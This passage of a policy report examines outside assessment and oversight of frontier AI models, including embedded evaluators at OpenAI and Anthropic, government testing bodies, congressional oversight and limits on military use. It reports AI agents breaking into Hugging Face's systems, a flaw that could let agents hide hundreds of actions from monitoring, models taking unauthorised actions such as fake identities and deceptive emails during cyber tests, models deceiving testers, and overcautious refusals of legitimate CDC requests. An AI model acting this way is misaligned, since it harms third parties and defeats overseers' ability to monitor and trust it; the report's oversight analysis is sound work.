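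In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued in a post of 29 September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer for a period with access to its internal systems and staff.

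The investigation of the attack had already shown why time on site matters. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they might have been left with an incomplete set.

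In September both leading developers promised outside assessors more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that embedded evaluators should have employee-level access and be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge on 12 September, promising "employee-like access". Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

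The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in late September. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document with President Trump. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and according to Reuters, it did not specify how the reviews should work. Four of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks signed it, but Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection did not.

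OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. As ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them, each has its own task:

- Apollo looks for subversion and checks whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR examines bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and tests the systems that monitor its agents.
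- Transluce, a research nonprofit, looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies after training.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The last arrangement looks a lot like contract work, as Mowshowitz points out. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence than an assessment designed for them would.

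Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion. Apollo will be able to query intermediate versions of models and see relevant code, datasets and training results, including the rewards and any available record of a model's reasoning. According to UA.News, the access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

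Access to people is narrower. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks only two of them are allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

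These terms fall well short of employee-like access. An employee can usually ask colleagues unplanned questions, which are how an outsider finds out about a system that nobody listed. For the models it covers, though, Apollo's assessment seems closer to AAL-2 than to the brief tests that were normal a year earlier.

OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in October. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. In the statement that Boise State Public Radio quotes, OpenAI defends the programme but does not explain the dismissals. Korbak's dismissal might make other staff more careful about what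 they tell assessors, though the employees' fears do not prove that they lost their jobs for supporting outside assessment.

The November agreements seem to have little to do with classified deployments. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", and a model running on a Pentagon network is in neither stage. Apollo and OpenAI could still choose to include a government model among those they examine, and METR might learn something relevant if a government model is derived from the training run it studies. But an assessor who finds no subversion at OpenAI has not examined how a model behaves with military tools, data and instructions.

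### Running tests on the developer's premises

Assessors who gain access need to protect their own secrets as well as the developer's, because a developer that learned the test questions could train its model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this "mutual privacy" in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. One way to provide it is to run the tests inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents neither side can read. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials involved only small systems that were not in service.

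Developers still rely mostly on physical measures to protect their secrets from outside assessors. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its live safeguards. The researchers had not verified the fixes.

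On a visit to a classified site, the assessor would similarly have an escort, use the host's computers and take nothing away. But she would need permission to bring in her own test software, and she might have to leave it there. The government could also watch the tests, which matters more if they examine the Pentagon's own settings than if the Pentagon only wants to know whether the model works.

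Some questions can be answered with very little classified access. At AAL-2, auditors develop statistical signatures of a model to confirm that the version they tested is the one in service. A cleared engineer could run the same comparison on a classified network and report only whether the versions matched. Outsiders could then tell whether tests of the commercial model still applied, though they would have to trust the engineer and whoever chose the copy for comparison.

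### Who decides what the public reads

Developers and assessors have argued most openly about publication. As recently as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. That was hard to reconcile with what both had said in September. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

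Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

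The fear of leaks is reasonable, because the details that help a rival are often the ones that show how dangerous a model is. But assessors also have reason to be cautious with unwelcome findings. Companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side", as one expert says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). METR and Redwood were unusually open about this pressure in their report on the Hugging Face attack. They said that, beyond the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

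Their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring had stricter terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. They expected later evaluations to be more transparent, and Apollo's terms do allow more transparency. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them.

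Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks, but it also means a frank employee's account may never reach the public in any detail.

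With classified material, the government would review the draft as well as the developer. It might remove both the redacted passage and the explanation of the redaction, and an assessor who thought the decision unfair could not settle the matter with the developer. Attestation could also fail, because OpenAI might be unable to confirm a true statement about a classified system. A note that it had declined could make readers wrongly suspect the company or reveal that the system exists. Besides confirming or declining, a contract for this kind of work would need a third answer, such as "OpenAI may not comment", that assessors could use for any question about government work.

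The government could also object to a report that contains no individual secret, under the rule that unclassified facts can become classified when compiled. Before she starts, an assessor should find out who will decide whether the rule applies to her report, and how quickly.

### How auditors handle secret weapons contracts

Listed American defence contractors have faced similar problems for decades, because they must publish audited accounts that include the results of classified programmes. They have two main sets of auditors. A private accounting firm, using staff with clearances where necessary, gives investors an opinion on the accounts as a whole. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), part of the Pentagon, checks the costs that contractors charge the government. It has cleared auditors for secret programmes and reports to the officials who manage the contracts.

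In its results for the second quarter of 2025, for example, Lockheed Martin reported a loss of $950 million on a classified programme in its aeronautics business. Shareholders learned the size of the loss without learning what the programme was.

Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act also makes a national-security exception to the rule that listed companies must keep accurate books and adequate internal accounting controls. It frees a person cooperating with a federal agency on a national-security matter from those duties only if the agency's head has issued a specific written directive under presidential authority. The directive must describe the facts that justify it, and it expires after a year unless the agency head renews it. The agency must keep a file of its directives and send the congressional intelligence committees a yearly summary.

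This exemption is much tighter than those in the AI laws. California's exception for conflicting federal contracts has no expiry date and requires no report. A clause modelled on section 13(b)(3) would make a named official responsible for each exemption and leave a record for Congress, though the public would still not know how often the government used it.

Financial auditing is a limited precedent for AI assessment. An auditor can add a secret loss to public ones because both are in dollars, but an AI assessor has no common unit for combining a failed safety test on a government model with a chatbot's results. Auditors can also check a company's books against bank records and government payments, while AI assessors have few such independent records. Auditors have more leverage too, because the Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept annual accounts if the auditor reports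 that restrictions prevented a proper audit. A company that refuses its auditor access is therefore in serious trouble, whereas an AI developer loses very little by refusing Apollo access to a government model.

### Options for AI assessments

The most direct option is to give assessors security clearances, though only some of the team would need them. Companies planning a merger sometimes use a "clean team", whose members see the other side's secrets and take no part in decisions that those secrets might influence. Brundage and colleagues suggest using the same approach in AI audits. One or two cleared members could examine the government model while their colleagues assessed the public one. Staffing would be a problem because the field is small and international, and the United States normally clears only its own citizens.

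The Pentagon would still have to agree that those members needed to know. It could settle this when it buys a model, by writing the assessment into the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with particularly strong ones for health and defence. A contract requirement would also give the developer a commercial reason to cooperate.

The cleared members could then write a classified annex to a public report. Only congressional committees, the Pentagon and the few people at the developer with the right clearances would read the annex. The public report could therefore be reassuring even when the annex contains alarming findings. To prevent that, the same lead assessor should sign both documents and state in the public report whether the annex changes its conclusions. If the government blocked even that statement, it would at least have to defend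 the decision to the committees.

More simply, an assessor without a clearance can publish a statement of what she did not see. *Audit Cards* (2025), drawing on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluations, proposes that every evaluation report describe its scope and the assessor's access to resources, among other context. For a developer with military customers, the statement could be short: "We tested two public models. The company also supplies models to the Defense Department, which we did not examine." Apollo has already agreed to list the questions it could not assess.

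Such a statement takes almost no effort and prevents the most likely misunderstanding, that a good report on the chatbot covers the whole company. But the assessor cannot mention a model it has never heard of, and the statement does not tell readers what to conclude about the parts left out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Secrecy law usually is an adequate justification, so treating the gap as evidence of wrongdoing would be unfair. The gap is not evidence of safety either, and the assessor should give no opinion on that part of the business.

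### Does a clearance make assessors dependent?

Critics of cleared assessment could say that it makes assessors dependent on the government instead of the developer. The government decides who gets a clearance and can revoke it, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have been very reluctant to review the merits of these decisions. An organisation that had built its business on classified assessments might hesitate to annoy the Pentagon. Brundage and colleagues face this difficulty because they want auditors free of political influence but accept that AAL-4 may require clearances.

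Assessors who rely on security clearances could realistically lose them for political reasons. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the suspension of clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Krebs resigned a week later. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) shows that ample access doesn't guarantee independent audits. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that DCAA supervisors had dropped findings and changed opinions without adequate evidence, and that contractors and Pentagon contracting officials had improperly influenced some audits.

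An assessor's dependence on the Pentagon for access matters more for some claims than for others. The Pentagon, like the public, has reasons to want an honest answer about whether a foreign power could steal a model or whether the model might disobey its operators. Their interests diverge when the question is whether the Pentagon removed safeguards or used a model outside the agreed limits. The assessor would then be reporting on the body that controls her access, and the developer might also prefer silence because it wants to keep its customer.

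Several measures would reduce the pressure on assessors. Their clearances could run for a fixed term, with written reasons for any early withdrawal, and they could have the right to take findings directly to the intelligence committees. Someone other than the developer or the Pentagon could pay them. It would also help if the organisation leading the assessment did most of its work on public models and could survive without classified access. Its uncleared staff could then tell the public that their cleared colleagues had lost access, even if they could not say what those colleagues had been examining.

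None of this would persuade a foreign government, which would see an assessor cleared by Washington as working for Washington. For domestic readers, a cleared assessor with these protections is still better than no assessor. Her findings on theft and loss of control would deserve more trust than those on how the Pentagon uses the model.

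## Testing and oversight by government bodies with security clearance

Government testers already have the clearances that private assessors would struggle to obtain. They can write test questions from secret documents, run a model inside a closed facility and compare its answers with what intelligence agencies know about foreign weapons. An outsider who asks a chatbot for help with a nuclear device can see whether it refuses, but may not be able to tell whether an answer would work, and the people who can tell are not free to explain.

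Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, is an example of what such tests can produce. The agency's specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. They later gave the company a list of warning signs that its technical staff were allowed to read, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous questions in a set of artificial conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. The public got a better safeguard and a detection rate, but not the warning signs or an account of how much help Claude could have given without the classifier.

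### CAISI and the British institute

The Commerce Department's CAISI, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the main American tester of commercial models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic have had evaluation agreements with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers.

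By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Tests of versions with weakened or no safeguards, like tests of a helpful-only model, give CAISI some idea of how a government model would behave.

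CAISI probably has no right to test a government model. The commerce secretary made CAISI the industry's point of contact for "commercial AI systems", and developers take part voluntarily. Four of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks are among the five developers that work with CAISI. The other four, Nvidia, Reflection, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, are not.

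The May announcement gave the number of evaluations but not the models or the results. CAISI has published detailed criticism of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, but the public often hears about flaws in American models from their developers. For example, OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together they let an attacker take over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, but a developer has much less reason to announce a flaw that it can't fix.

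CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. Tom's Hardware reported in May that it had no permanent basis in law and that its previous director, Collin Burns, had held the job for four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, which was in a dispute with the administration. This doesn't show that anyone has altered a test result, but the next director knows how quickly they could lose the job.

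Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work within the civilian science ministry. It too depends on developers' consent and has no regulatory powers. It tells the public more, though often without naming the model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 systems and reported that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. Its experts needed 10 minutes to do this for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

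The institute has also published accounts of its own mishaps. During its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off their cyber-safety classifiers. A closed classified network would have contained most of these actions, but the public might never have heard about anything that went wrong there.

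### Executive Order 14409, step by step

CAISI looked like the natural home for tests before release until 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order gave the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and belongs to the Pentagon. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out roughly this process:

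1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
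3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the threshold, the list of covered models or the results. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

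The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but useful for making a pathogen could fall below it. The order also fits military work badly. A model built only for a classified network may never go to trusted partners, in which case the 30-day period before that release would not apply. The Pentagon may well test such a model before using it, but it would do so as the buyer.

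The review process is voluntary, but developers might not feel free to decline after the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's models in June. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the department used export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after private negotiations.

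### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the order's deadline of 1 August and briefed the largest developers on it three days later, but did not publish it. Nolan's sources say it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limits on use by the developer's employees. If so, the government has some control over how developers use unreleased models internally, which most rules do not cover.

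Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August. In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they accepted that the government may have had real security concerns in June but objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions". Their nine questions included which legal powers the administration relies on, how a company can contest a decision and whether independent experts can take part in the testing. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and called for a framework in statute. No reply appears to be public. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not released its framework for testing AI models.

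Smaller developers have a more commercial complaint. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Their makers avoid a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Even companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 organisations, warns that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. The signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, which seldom agree on regulation.

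The legal group Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September to obtain the framework (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus found that it had redacted almost everything except the names of two officials who took part in the discussion (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

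There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, and not only from developers, because a hostile state could learn from them which attacks worry the NSA. The same reasoning does not seem to apply to the testing procedure. Companies need to know how to submit a model and how to appeal, and neither would help anyone attack critical infrastructure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes two proposals that would keep the tests secret. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch an error. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.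 Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the standards institute NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or a power company could find out whether it qualifies.

The proposal on partners would cost little and is easy to support. The research centres would also be an improvement, but several on the federation's list work mainly for the Pentagon, so they would be less well placed to contradict the NSA than to contradict a developer.

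### Who checks the Pentagon's own use

Tests before release examine what a model can do. Other bodies, most of them older than the technology, are responsible for checking whether the Pentagon then uses the model competently and lawfully.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to judge their own weapons. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapons programme generally cannot go into full production until it has completed these tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff of 94 by about half and give up its contractor support. The Pentagon said this would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year.

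AI models change every few months and may need new tests each time, which a smaller office might find harder to handle than a fixed number of aircraft and missiles. The office also concentrates on major programmes, whereas the Pentagon bought its first frontier models through prototype agreements. Some of the most widely used military AI could therefore miss this kind of operational testing.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing and a design that lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive covers weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities. A language model that suggests targets for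 an officer to approve is probably not a weapon system under the directive, so it would not normally need this review. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without congressional approval, although the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires it to report changes.

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate almost anything in the department and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. But the secretary may stop an inquiry that needs operational plans or intelligence if he thinks national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

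Congressional committees have the strongest formal powers because they can demand documents, take secret testimony and cut off funding. Their access to information varies by programme. For the most sensitive special access programs, the Pentagon may inform only the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee, and these members may have no cleared adviser able to judge a technical claim about a model.

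Congress sets Pentagon policy each year mainly through the defence authorisation act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House passed its version for fiscal 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved another. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the act's future as uncertain because the parties disagreed about total defence spending and possible action against Iran. AI provisions in either version are not binding until Congress agrees on one text and it becomes law.

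Meanwhile the earlier acts apply. The act for 2025 requires annual reports to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses and to produce a common assessment method by June 2027. This is the most relevant of the three acts to chatbots on classified networks, because it isn't limited to weapons. The team's leader is the chief digital and AI officer, whose office awarded the 2025 contracts.

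Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and have promised close scrutiny of Pentagon contracts. On 20 November 2026 President Trump made that harder by ordering all federal contractors to notify the White House of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever officials consider privileged (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*). A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones.

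This affects the dispute over whether OpenAI agreed to supply a model that rarely refuses. A committee could still ask OpenAI for the signed contract, which would be hard to argue is a confidential White House deliberation. That argument would be easier to make about the drafts and emails that would show how the refusal clause came about. *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) points out that executive privilege is far from absolute, but that fights over it can be long. The model in dispute might be obsolete before a court ruled.

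### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI weakens oversight by people with security clearance. Citizens cannot see national-security decisions, so they rely on committees, courts, inspectors general and the government's own lawyers to check that those decisions are lawful and competent, largely by asking officials to justify them. The two black boxes are the secrecy around these decisions and the AI model itself, because even its developer often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. An overseer with every clearance can ask why the military attacked a certain building and learn only that a system ranked it highly, for reasons that nobody in the room can give.

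Few people have both a security clearance and the skill to examine a model. The table compares the bodies above on clearance, technical skill and power to compel action. The entries on technical skill are judgements based on each body's role and staffing.

| Body | Can it see secret work? | Can it examine a model? | Can it force a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | In some tests, with other agencies | Yes, often without safeguards | No |
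| NSA, under Order 14409 | Yes | Yes, for cyber capabilities | Not under the order; other agencies have export controls |
| Operational test office | Yes | To some extent, with about half its former staff | It can hold up major programmes |
| Pentagon inspector general | Yes, unless the secretary objects | Only with outside help | No, but it can embarrass |
| Congressional committees | Mostly | Hardly | Yes, through money, subpoenas and law |

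Deeks seems broadly right about the state of oversight. The bodies that understand models best either have no power over the Pentagon or are part of it, while Congress has the power but lacks the engineers. Still, the problem is mainly staffing and organisation, and Congress could correct much of it even if researchers get no better at explaining how models work.

Her point about opacity is stronger for some checks than for others. A tester can measure how often a model misidentifies an ambulance without knowing why it does so. Software can also keep a complete record of what each user asked and what the model answered, while few human analysts leave a complete record of their work. Opacity is most harmful when an overseer has to judge a single decision, because knowing that a model has a 2% error rate doesn't show why it put a particular building on a target list.

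Deeks has suggested borrowing from the law on covert action, which requires the president to approve each operation and report it to the intelligence committees. A similar law for the riskiest military uses of AI would make a named person responsible for each decision and require the government to tell Congress that the use exists. It would not give the committees anyone who could test the model, so it would work best if they also had their own technical staff.

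### When the customer is also the examiner

Under most of these arrangements, the Pentagon examines products it wants to use. The NSA decides which models cross the cyber threshold, and it has obvious uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. The chief digital and AI officer buys models and will lead the team that assesses them. As with cleared assessors, the conflict of interest is greatest for safeguards that limit how the customer can use a model.

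One remedy is to move the examiner out of the security agencies. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Congress made a similar change in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A civilian agency would still need cleared staff and a legal right to enter military sites. CAISI is already civilian, but its independence from the Pentagon helps very little without such staff and access.

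A closer precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the plants that make American nuclear weapons. Its staff have clearances and examine secret sites, but the board normally publishes its recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. The board cannot order a plant to close, yet it still met resistance. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to sites and staff, and Congress had to strengthen the board's rights by law.

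A similar board for military AI could examine government models without having bought them, and could publish advice such as "test again after every change to the refusal settings" without describing a mission. It would be better suited to reviewing the risks of theft and loss of control than to reviewing targeting, which military lawyers and commanders already handle. It would also have to compete for the few AI specialists with security clearance.

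### How a cleared employee can report a problem

An engineer who installs models on a classified network may notice a problem long before an inspector does. If she finds that someone has switched off a safeguard the contract requires, giving classified details to a journalist could be a crime. She is not allowed to discuss those details even with her own company's safety team if its members lack clearances.

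Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code forbids Pentagon contractors from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to specified recipients. These include a manager whose job includes investigating misconduct, the Pentagon official who oversees the contract, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the Justice Department and members of Congress. If the matter is classified, the employee must also make sure that the recipient is authorized to hear it. If the employer retaliates, the inspector general investigates, and the employee may eventually sue.

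For work with intelligence agencies, a 1998 law allows a contractor's employee to take an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass a credible complaint to the intelligence committees. An employee who wants to go to the committees directly must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions on how to do so securely.

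The switched-off safeguard probably qualifies under section 4701, because it may breach the contract or the law. Many worrying discoveries about AI are less clear-cut. No law is broken when a model occasionally deceives its testers, and lawyers could argue at length about whether this poses a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", as the section requires. The 1998 law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an agency might describe a dispute over acceptable risk as one.

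Section 4701 can make an employer reinstate a whistleblower, but the government controls her clearance, and she may be unable to do her job without it. Other rules forbid officials to revoke a clearance as a reprisal, but proving the motive is difficult, and the courts rarely interfere. California's SB 53 also protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but its exclusion for lawful federal activity and the rules on classified information limit that protection.

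The November order on contractors does not appear to stop an employee from approaching Congress on her own initiative. But if a committee then asks the company about her report, the company must notify the White House, which could alert the officials she complained about. None of the channels leads to AI specialists. CAISI could probably judge her evidence faster than an inspector general could, but section 4701 does not list it as a recipient. Congress could add a cleared technical office to that list with a one-sentence amendment.

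## Limits on military use, and who can check them

Inspectors and employees can report a breach only if someone has set a limit. Developers have five main ways to limit what a military customer does with a model. They can write terms into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, put filters around it, control where it runs, or send staff with security clearances to work beside the users.

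Much of what the public knows about how these limits work on a classified network comes from court cases. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on its Claude models, and the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. In the cases that followed, Anthropic described in sworn statements how little it could see once the military had its model.

### What a developer can see on a classified network

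The entries below on contracts, filters and hosting are based mainly on the record of that case. The others are inferences from how the technology and the secrecy rules work.

| Limit | What the developer can observe | What the customer can change | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Almost nothing directly | Not the wording, but it can ignore the wording | A leak, a lawsuit, an audit or a contractor's remark |
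| Trained refusals | Nothing, unless a user complains | Prompts and standing instructions; the model itself, if the customer can retrain it | A tester finds that the model answers what it should refuse |
| Filters | Only what the customer shares | Possibly the settings, and who reads the alerts | Someone with access reads the logs |
| Control over where the model runs | General activity if the developer hosts it; nothing after handing it over | Which software and weapons connect to it | A copy turns up on another system |
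| Cleared staff on site | Whatever their own work involves | Which projects and logs they may see | They notice it and tell someone with clearance |

Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national-security users, is the best-documented example. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy. It could not read the military's prompts or directly observe how the model was used.

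According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. This use may have been within the policy if officers made every decision to fire. Anthropic could not have found out whether they did by looking at its own systems.

Trained refusals still work where the company cannot monitor use, because the training is part of the model file. But a model can judge a request only by what the user tells it. Analysing 10,000 phone records is much the same task whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans, and the user doesn't have to say which. Refusals are therefore better at blocking dangerous content, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, than forbidden purposes.

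Models also sometimes refuse legitimate government requests. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to give the agency suitable access.

Anthropic's commercial filters can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The monitor in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Someone at the Pentagon or one of its contractors presumably can, and an inspector general looking for surveillance of Americans could usefully start with those scores.

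A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. Anthropic cannot do this on the Pentagon's systems, because its role ends when it supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or recall it. Nobody can patch Claude like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Anthropic keeps some influence over later versions because it could withhold the replacement.

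Engineers on site have the best chance of seeing a breach as it happens. However, they see only the work they support, and the customer decides how much that is. Their job is also to make the system useful rather than to inspect it.

### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

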